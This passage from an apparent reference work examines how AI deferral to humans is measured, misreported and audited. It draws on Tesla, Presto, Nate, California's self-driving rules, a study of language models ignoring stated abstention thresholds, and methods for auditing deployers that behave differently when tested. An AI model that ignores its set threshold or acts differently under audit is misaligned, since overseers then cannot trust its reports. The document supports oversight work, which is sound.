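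A prompt that users approve without reading can also serve the seller's interests, because it interrupts users only briefly and still lets the seller shift blame to them, as in the cost model. The published figures do not show that Anthropic or OpenAI chose their defaults for this reason. Publishing the 93% figure makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that an approval proves the user understood the action.

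### Control that arrives too late

A handover can also fail because the person has no time to act. Driver assistance systems steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

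Where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before the crash. In the 11 crashes with detailed vehicle data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Most of the drivers appeared to have their hands on the wheel, as the system required. They had the authority and several seconds to intervene, but the system had given them little reason to think they needed to.

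NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do, and it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

NHTSA's findings show that control passed to the driver too late to be useful. NHTSA did not find that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame, although some people drew that conclusion from the one-second figure. A system that recognises an obstacle too late will also disengage too late, and a driver who brakes or steers at the last moment can switch it off. Tesla also says that its safety statistics include crashes in which Autopilot disengaged within five seconds of impact.

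NHTSA's reporting rules make it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from such a handover. The manufacturer must treat the system as in use if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. An AI deployer could likewise record an error as the AI's if the AI handled the case until shortly before the error occurred.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

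One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. They had over four minutes before impact, much longer than the Tesla drivers, but they had to take over suddenly and make sense of a confusing situation. An employee who takes over a long customer service chat can face a milder version of the same problem.

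A human in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. They blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

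### Laws that depend on a human being involved

Some laws protect people only if no human took part in the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives a company a reason to add a token human reviewer. A clerk who spends ten seconds confirming each of 10,000 decisions would finish in less than 28 hours. That could be much cheaper than giving 10,000 people the right to contest an automated decision.

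European regulators and courts have tried to prevent this. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule by inventing human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In that case, a loan officer's signature on the refusal is not enough to avoid the rule.

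Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

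Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

California's privacy regulator has instead defined what counts as human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A business falls outside them only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Their duties include telling people about it in advance and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

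A company in California can still avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, but the reviewer now has to analyse each decision. Someone who signs 50 decisions in ten seconds without opening a file would probably not qualify. The definition would be harder to apply to a reviewer who opens every file but risks discipline for disagreeing with the software too often. Neither the California rules nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects reviewers from such penalties.

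## What a reported deferral rate can hide

Two shops report that their AI defers 10% of refund requests to a human. Both receive the 1,000 requests from the first example in this reference, on which the AI makes 76 errors. One shop defers the 100 requests on which the AI is least confident, and the other defers 100 at random. As before, a review costs $4, an error costs $40, and reviewers correct every error they see. The table also includes a shop that defers only requests on which the AI is 98% confident, and one that defers nothing.

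| Requests deferred | Errors caught | Errors that reach customers | Error rate on retained cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 least confident | 33 | 43 | 4.8% | $2,120 |
| 100 at random | 7.6 | 68.4 | 7.6% | $3,136 |
| 100 of the most confident | 2 | 74 | 8.2% | $3,360 |
| None | 0 | 76 | 7.6% | $3,040 |

(The figures are averages.)

Each random review costs $4 and prevents an average of 0.076 errors, worth about $3, so the shop would save money by deferring nothing.

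Few shops would deliberately choose cases at random, but a shop comes close if its AI's confidence score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, or if handovers depend on something unrelated to accuracy, such as the customer's wording. A shop may also send reviewers a random sample to measure the AI's accuracy, which is useful, but it should count those reviews separately.

To tell these shops apart, an outsider could ask how often reviewers change the AI's proposed answer. Reviewers change 33% of the answers they see at the shop that defers the least confident cases, 7.6% at the one that defers at random and 2% at the one that defers easy cases. This comparison works only if reviewers actually check the answers. The error rate on cases the AI keeps also helps, although a deployer can lower it by having the AI keep only easy cases. Chatrath and colleagues recommend a "deployment profile",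 which reports the amount of human review alongside the reliability achieved, the cost and the assumptions behind the figures.

### Changing the rate without changing the oversight

A deployer can also change its deferral rate by counting differently. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a shop for a refund in one month, and the AI puts 100 of them in a queue for a person. Of those 100, 30 give up waiting, 20 reach one of the shop's employees, and 50 reach an outside call centre. A second AI model checks the first one's answers to another 150 customers. Every row of this table describes the same month.

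| What the shop counts | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the queue | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Customers who reached a person | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |
| Customers who reached the shop's own employees | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Each question as a separate case | 100 of 2,500 | 4% |
| Parcel-tracking enquiries as extra cases | 100 of 2,000 | 5% |
| Only the quietest week | 12 of 200 | 6% |
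| Answers that the second AI checked, as well as the queue | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |

A shop could report 2% to impress investors or 25% to reassure a regulator. The 25% is wrong under the definition of deferral used here, because it counts cases that the second AI checks and no human sees. The other figures are accurate if the shop explains how it counted.

The choice of what counts as a case matters most for AI agents. If an agent takes 50 steps per task and asks its user for permission once per task, it defers on 2% of its steps but interrupts the user on 100% of its tasks.

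Adding parcel-tracking enquiries halves the rate because the AI never hands them to a human. The shop may simply have given its AI a new job, with no intent to deceive. But a manager who sees the rate fall from 10% to 5% may conclude that the AI has improved at handling refunds. Reporting a separate rate for each type of case would prevent this mistake.

Counting everyone in the queue makes the rate too high because it includes the 30 customers who never reached a person. Like counting silence as a resolution, it records a result for people who got no help. A deployer could then raise its rate by sending more customers to a queue that nobody answers.

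The shop can also pick a favourable period by leaving busy weeks out of its report. Unlike inflating a baseline, this needs no planning, because the shop can do it after seeing the figures.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, sold a system that took customers' orders at drive-throughs. In January 2023, Presto told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The figure counted interventions by restaurant staff but not those by workers Presto had hired abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India.

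The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the system in an order against the company, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). In the first version that used Presto's own technology, launched in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker abroad read the text and entered the customer's order, and the system then read a confirmation aloud. The software could not process any order without a worker. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

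Humans took part in every order in the first version of Presto's technology, although the published figure suggested they took part in less than 5%. A stock analyst who followed Presto had assumed that the figure counted any human involvement. By December 2023, even under Presto's own definition, the share of orders handled without human intervention averaged 85% across restaurants that used the technology and reached 95% at only some of them.

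Presto had also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. Those restaurants used another company's technology, and Presto did not independently verify the figures that company supplied.

A restaurant owner could legitimately use the non-intervention rate to judge how much time the system saved the restaurant's employees, ignoring workers whom somebody else paid. But investors needed to know about those workers, because Presto might have to hire more of them as it added restaurants.

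In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues that the term "automation rate" would wrongly imply to customers that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its use of human workers only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to violate the same securities laws again but did not fine it, after considering its finances, cooperation and corrections. The SEC did not need to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough under the main provision involved.

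### The charges over Nate

The shopping app Nate promised to complete purchases on other companies' websites with a single tap. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to their press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases without human help except in certain "edge cases". The prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

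Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and falsely described the data as a trade secret. If so, the company had measured the rate correctly, and outsiders would have learned more from the dashboard than from anything Nate published.

*The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarises other allegations from the criminal case and a parallel SEC civil case. Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and prioritised investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. If so, investors who tested the app would have received better service than ordinary customers. An auditor who places test orders could be misled in the same way if the company can recognise those orders.

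These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released him on a $250,000 bond. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel called it the first case about a company's statements on AI to move towards trial instead of settling.

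### Why investors' preferences matter

Investors may pay more for a company that needs little human labour, which gives the company a reason to report a low deferral rate. This incentive can be much larger than a per-case fee. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million, as much as Intercom would earn from about 40 million resolutions at $0.99 each. Presto was trying to present itself as a fast-growing AI company when it went public in September 2022, and investors put about $55.5 million into a related share sale.

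A company can satisfy such investors by deferring fewer cases or by changing what it counts as a deferral. Changing the count may do customers less direct harm. Presto's diners, for example, still had a person entering their orders, which probably made the orders more accurate. But a restaurant chain that believed the published rate might conclude that the AI could safely work alone, and a competitor might remove its own human workers to match that rate.

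Securities law deals with only part of this problem. It punishes companies that mislead investors, but a company that defers too few cases and accurately reports its low rate has not misled them.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report a figure similar to a deferral rate. Under rules dating from 2014, they had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how many miles their cars had driven and how often the cars had "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, for a car with a test driver, a disengagement meant that the autonomous mode ended because the technology had failed or because the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

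Companies had to decide when safety had required the driver to take over, and Apple's figures show how much this decision could affect the reported rate. In July 2018, Apple began to separate out "important disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or broken a traffic rule. Consumer Watchdog quotes Apple's letter to the DMV, which reported 28 of these over 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Counting all the disengagements in Apple's 2018 data gives one every 1.1 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The two figures cover different parts of the year, so better technology could explain some of the gap. But a few months of progress could not plausibly explain a difference of about 1,800 times, and AppleInsider reports that Apple called its earlier count "over-inclusive".

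Apple then reported one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and one every 145 miles in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). By 2019, Apple's cars had become about 100 times better measured against the 1.1-mile figure, or 17 times worse measured against the 2,005-mile figure.

The definition affects comparisons between companies just as much. Waymo (2019), another developer of self-driving cars, publicised its 2018 rate of one disengagement every 11,017 miles on its blog. That distance is about 10,000 times Apple's figure under the broader definition, but only five or six times Apple's figure under the narrower one.

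Even with a common definition, the figures would have been hard to compare. A mile on an empty road counted as much as a mile in a crowded city, so a company could improve its rate by adding easy miles, as a shop can by adding parcel-tracking enquiries. The reports left out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and driving under a *deployment permit*, which allows commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, and the disengagement reports covered none of the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

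In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV described the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But the reports gave the miles and disengagements for every company, so anyone could calculate a ranking.

A rate like this can also discourage caution. A test driver who takes over a self-driving car whenever something looks wrong may add disengagements to the company's record that a driver who waits might avoid. Similarly, an AI that defers a doubtful case raises a deferral rate that its deployer may want to keep low.

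### What California requires now

California adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions taking effect later. They replace disengagement reports with several other measures:

- **System failures:** cases in which a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
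- **Immobilisations:** cases in which a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue without a person to drive or retrieve it.
- **Hard braking:** a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Miles travelled:** the total distance driven.

Companies must report hard braking only for cars with a testing permit. The other measures and the new crash-report requirements also cover cars with a deployment permit.

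In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. This description of the old rule is broader than the rule's own definition, which suggests that even the rule's meaning was unclear. Some commenters on the proposal had asked for a measure of system failures instead, arguing that the old reports could be burdensome and include many events unrelated to safety.

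The hard braking measure is less open to interpretation because a car's sensors can record speed and deceleration. But companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure. If a driver takes over because the car seems about to misjudge a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule would have counted the takeover if it was necessary for safety.

The immobilisation reports for self-driving cars would be the most useful model for reporting on AI systems that defer to people. A company must record how many minutes a car was stopped before a human drove it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A shop could similarly record how long each customer waited after its AI referred them to a human, and what happened in the meantime. These records would show whether customers were being sent to a queue that nobody answers.

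### When a language model ignores its stated threshold

A deployer can report its deferral threshold as well as its deferral rate, but the AI may not follow that threshold. This is a particular risk when the threshold is an instruction in a language model's prompt, such as "hand over any case on which you are less than 90% sure." The *stated threshold* here is 90%. The *effective threshold* is the confidence below which the model hands cases over in practice, if it behaves consistently enough to have one.

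*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether language models follow instructions to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, when their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, from three stages of their training. The prompts also included a scoring rule. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 points from answering, so it should answer. A model that is 70% sure should abstain. If a deployer passes every abstention to a person, the abstention threshold is also a deferral threshold.

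Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, the reply format. Half of the prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the models' average abstention rate on the same 500 factual questions.

| Reply format | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

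At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should lead to more abstentions.

With the extra line, the models abstained so often that there was little room for an increase, but this cannot explain why abstention fell without the line. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points.

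Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%.

The models might have been bad at judging their own accuracy. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (no response to the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can therefore respond to a threshold in one test and barely respond to it in another that is closer to real use.

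Training did not reliably solve the problem. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, the model answered 93% to 94%. A deployer could add such a request just to save space on a phone screen.

Software outside the model can enforce a threshold more consistently, because raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion did not always produce accurate probabilities on new material.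 When Moon based it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

The study tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, so its results may not apply to the strongest models or to decisions about refunds. Moon cites earlier research in which four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. The Claude model in *Counting the Bandages* also responded to the costs stated in its prompt.

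A threshold written in the prompt shows what the deployer asked for, but the deployer has to check whether the AI follows it. If a shop changes the number in its prompt from 90% to 50% and the AI still defers the same cases, the number is not controlling deferral. The shop also has to repeat the check after any change to the model or the prompt, including changes that don't mention the threshold.

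## How to test a deferral threshold

To tell whether its AI defers the right cases, a deployer has to know how often the AI's answers are wrong in the cases it doesn't defer. Even a complete record of its thresholds and prompts won't show this, and normally nobody checks those answers. For deferred cases, the deployer has the human's answer, which may also be wrong.

### Why ordinary records mislead

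With a threshold of 90%, the AI in the first example decides 800 of the shop's 1,000 refund requests itself and gets 28 of them wrong, or 3.5%. The shop's ordinary records don't contain this error rate. If the shop compares the AI's proposed answers with its reviewers' decisions, it learns only about the 200 deferred requests, on which the AI is wrong 24% of the time. If the reviewers approve whatever the AI proposes, the shop finds no errors even there. If it counts complaints instead, and one in four affected customers complains, it finds 7 errors in the 800 cases, or 0.9%.

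Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the correct answer or outcome for a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied it in bail decisions. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) describes it with two variables. *D* is 1 if the judge releases a defendant, and *Y* records whether the defendant then returns to court. When *D* is 0, *Y* is missing, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Testing a model only on people with known outcomes can therefore give a biased estimate of its performance, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains.

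Statistical methods can sometimes correct the bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does so under two assumptions. Among cases that look the same in the data, whether the outcome is known must not depend on what the outcome is. Every kind of case must also have some chance of a known outcome. The first assumption fails if the judge saw something that isn't in the data. The second often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts always make the same decision about some kind of person, the labelled data may include no one of that kind, so a model can only extrapolate to them. An AI that never defers refunds under $20 creates the same gap in a shop's records.

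A shop can pick retained refund requests at random and have somebody check them, which makes both assumptions true by design, provided the checkers can work out the right answer. This isn't an option for a court, which can't release people at random just to see what they do.

### Four ways to test

The costs below assume an independent check costs $10. That is more than the shop's ordinary $4 review because the checker reads the whole conversation and looks up the returns policy.

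| Test | What it detects | What it can miss | Cost in the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of retained cases | A high overall error rate, including confident mistakes | A badly placed threshold; rare but serious errors | $3,000 for 300 cases |
| Check more of the marginal cases | A threshold that is too low, or overconfidence near it | Confident mistakes far from the threshold | $1,150 for 115 cases |
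| Assign cases near the threshold to the AI or a human at random | Whether deferral improves the result | Effects on other customers in the queue | About $4,900 for 412 cases |
| Compare deferral by group, hour, workload and financial period | A threshold that moves | A threshold that is always wrong | An analyst's time |

### Checking retained cases at random

Suppose checkers examine 300 randomly chosen retained cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would have no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same limit, so 30 clean cases would only show that the rate is below about 10%. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a company with a million cases as for one with 20,000.

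Most samples will contain some errors. At the shop's true error rate of 3.5%, a typical sample of 300 contains about ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 6%. An auditor could detect a disastrous error rate from that sample but couldn't tell a good month from a mediocre one. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point on either side would take roughly 1,300 cases.

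When errors are rare, even a few mistakes by the checkers can greatly inflate the measured error rate. If the true rate is 3.5% and the checkers misjudge 2% of cases, they will measure about 5.4%, because they wrongly fault some of the many correct answers. Two checkers could examine each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should all decide on the right answer before seeing the AI's, so that it doesn't sway them.

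A random sample is also a poor way to find rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 5,000 cases has only about a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, even if each one costs a customer thousands of dollars. If such mistakes are possible, the auditor should sample large payments or other high-stakes cases separately.

### Checking more of the marginal cases

The shop's marginal cases are the 200 requests on which its AI is 92% confident, and 8% of them are wrong. A random sample of 36 of these will contain at least one error about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 36 are correct is 0.92³⁶, or about 0.05. An auditor sampling from all retained cases would need to check 85 for the same chance of finding an error.

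The auditor has to find out whether the error rate among marginal cases is above 10%, the rate at which a review pays for itself. One error doesn't show that the threshold is wrong, because the shop expects some.

Now suppose the AI is overconfident about these marginal cases and gets 15% of them wrong, so the shop should defer them. The error rate across all retained cases rises from 3.5% to 5.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor would need to check about 785 randomly chosen retained cases, at a cost of $7,850. Detecting the rise from 8% to 15% among marginal cases alone would take about 115 checks, or $1,150. Random sampling is more expensive because three-quarters of the checks go to requests on which the AI is 98% confident, where the error rate hasn't changed.

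The auditor can apply the same test to cases the AI only just deferred. If the AI would have been right on nearly all of them, the threshold is too high. These checks take less work because a human has already decided the cases, although the auditor should have some of those decisions checked too.

U.S. Bank ran tests of this kind on its alerts for years, so they are practical even in a large organisation. But they can't find errors the AI makes with high confidence, and it may make such errors about whole groups of people. A deployer can cover both risks by dividing its checks. Out of 300, it might use 200 on marginal cases and 100 on the rest. It then has to weight the results, because marginal cases are two-thirds of the checks but only a quarter of all retained cases. At the shop's normal error rates of 8% for marginal cases and 2% for the rest, it would find about 18 errors, which is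 6% of the cases checked. The correct estimate for all retained cases is a quarter of 8% plus three-quarters of 2%, or 3.5%.

### Assigning cases at random

The tests so far measure the AI's mistakes, but not whether a human would do better. To find out, the deployer can randomly assign cases near the threshold to the AI or a human. Independent checkers then judge both sets of results. Random assignment also deals with selective labels, because the two sets of cases differ only by chance before they are decided.

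If the AI gets 8% of these cases wrong and humans get 2% wrong, about 206 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking all 412 results costs $4,120, and the human reviews cost another $824. If humans get 5% wrong, the trial needs about 1,060 cases in each group.

However, the shop can justify a review only if humans are more accurate by over ten percentage points, so showing just that they are more accurate does not settle where the threshold belongs. A trial with 206 cases in each group would typically find a six-point advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to ten points. The shop would need roughly 460 cases in each group for a good chance of ruling out a ten-point advantage.

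Deciding by chance who gets a human is easier to justify near the right threshold, where the expected loss is small because the two options have almost the same total cost. Suppose the AI has a 92% chance of getting a case right. Sending it to an accurate reviewer costs the shop $4 and prevents $3.20 of expected harm, a net loss of 80 cents. If the chance is 85%, letting the AI settle the case saves $4 but adds $6 of expected harm, a net loss of $2. The loss grows with distance from the threshold, so the trial should include only a narrow range of cases. This justification is weaker if the deployer leaves harm to customers out of its calculation. A hospital would need ethical approval before it assigned patients by chance.

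A trial that sends half of the marginal cases to people also makes everyone else wait longer, which may harm customers in both groups. The deployer could instead choose between two thresholds at random each day and compare whole days. That would capture the effect on waiting times, but it would take longer, because each day counts as roughly one observation, however many customers it has.

### Comparing groups and periods

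For the last test, an auditor needs only good records. The auditor compares how often the AI defers across customer groups, times of day, workload levels and financial periods. For example, a shop whose prepaid AI resolutions expire at the end of the month has a reason to have the AI defer less in the last few days.

Chance explains little of the variation in deferral rates when samples are large. If a shop's AI gets 7,000 requests a week and usually defers 20% of them, the shop would expect 1,400 deferrals, and chance would typically move that number by about 33. A drop to 18% means 140 fewer deferrals, which is very unlikely to be luck. But customers may have asked easier questions that week, so the auditor should compare requests of the same type on which the AI had the same confidence. If the AI usually defers requests at 85% confidence but handles half of them itself in the last week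 of the quarter, the effective threshold has moved.

Deferral rates are harder to estimate in small groups. With 100 customers, a true rate of 20% can easily appear as anything from 12% to 28%. An auditor who makes 100 comparisons at the customary 5% significance level should also expect about five to look unusual by chance. Naming the most important comparisons before seeing the data reduces this problem and stops a deployer from choosing the flattering ones afterwards.

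A threshold may move for a legitimate reason, such as reviewers being busy. The comparison shows when it moved, and the auditor then has to find out who decided to move it and why.

Such variation can also reveal the AI's accuracy. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision makers' rules, because a person whose outcome is unknown under one rule might have had a known outcome under another. Suppose the shop's AI defers requests at 85% confidence in the morning but handles them itself in the evening, when the shop has fewer staff. If similar customers write at both times, the morning reviewers' decisions suggest how often the AI is wrong in the evening. This comparison adds almost no expense, but the auditor has to justify assuming that the customers are similar, since evening customers might be buying different things.

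### Testing a threshold on new cases

A deployer that tries many thresholds on the same 300 cases will probably choose one that did well partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore choose the review policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on a separate set. The policy passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the target. If the deployer changes the policy after seeing the result, it needs to test the new policy on a new set of cases.

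This is a demanding standard. Suppose a shop promises that no more than 5% of results will be wrong. With 300 test cases, the interval would stay within 5% only if there were eight or fewer errors (2.7%). Twelve errors would fail the test, even though the error rate would be only 4%. The shop could then use a larger sample or accept that the evidence does not yet support the promise.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculate how accurate the reviewers must be for the policy to pass. Suppose the shop wants at most 40 wrong results in 1,000 requests. The AI accounts for 28 of them, so reviewers can make at most 12 mistakes on the 200 deferred cases. Ignoring sampling error, they must be right at least 94% of the time. An auditor can test directly whether reviewers are that accurate, which a shop that assumed its reviewers were perfect would have no reason to do.

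The sample also has to match the claim. Ten requests from one customer are less informative than one request from each of ten customers, because the AI may make the same mistake on all of that customer's requests. Chatrath and colleagues would treat the customer as the unit here.

### When the deployer knows about the test

All of these methods can fail if the deployer behaves differently during an audit. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A deployer could do something similar by raising its threshold for a week, adding reviewers, or treating the auditor's test accounts differently.

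Two papers study how much an auditor can learn when a company can change its model in response to the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang consider an auditor who sends a model selected questions, after which the company may switch to any other model that gives the same answers to them. A good audit limits how far the replacement can depart from the audit's result. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues prove that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions does better than random sampling. Both papers are about fairness between groups, but auditing deferral poses the same difficulty, because a company can handle the auditor's 500 test requests perfectly and still treat everyone else as it likes.

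An auditor can largely avoid this by sampling real cases after the AI has settled them, because the deployer can't know in advance which cases to handle carefully. The auditor, not the deployer, has to draw the sample, and the list of cases has to be complete. Comparing that list with outside records, such as the shop's bank payments or its call centre's invoices, would reveal some missing cases.

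The timing of the sample also matters. Suppose a shop lowers its threshold on 20 of its 250 working days. An auditor who examines ten random days has about a 43% chance of missing all 20. Spreading the same number of cases across every working day would include all 20, although the auditor would still need enough cases from those days to notice a difference.

The deployer also has to record, for each case, the version of the model and the prompt, the threshold, the AI's confidence, its proposed answer and the time of any handover. A separate log should show who changed the threshold or the limit on the review queue, when and why. A log that people can edit later is weak evidence, so the deployer can give an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The auditor can then detect later edits, but not entries that were false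 when the deployer wrote them.

The simplest way to check that customers get the same model as the one under test is to rerun logged cases through the test version and compare the results. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should repeat each case several times and look for a systematic difference in deferral. If the model is small enough, the cryptographic proof described earlier would be a stronger check.

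### Who should audit, and with what access

The deployer's own staff can run all four tests most cheaply, and they know the cases best. But they work for the people who set the threshold. At U.S. Bank, employees found the problem years before anyone fixed it. A vendor paid per resolution also has a conflict of interest. An outside firm is more independent, though less so if it depends on the deployer for its next contract.

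AI developers have recently faced the same question about evaluators of their models. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

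In the October announcement, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. The team's six members have company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

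These terms are a clear improvement on METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the earlier terms allowed Anthropic to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers have to rely on the reviewers' statement that it didn't influence their conclusions.

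The value of the right to publish depends on what the company redacts. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

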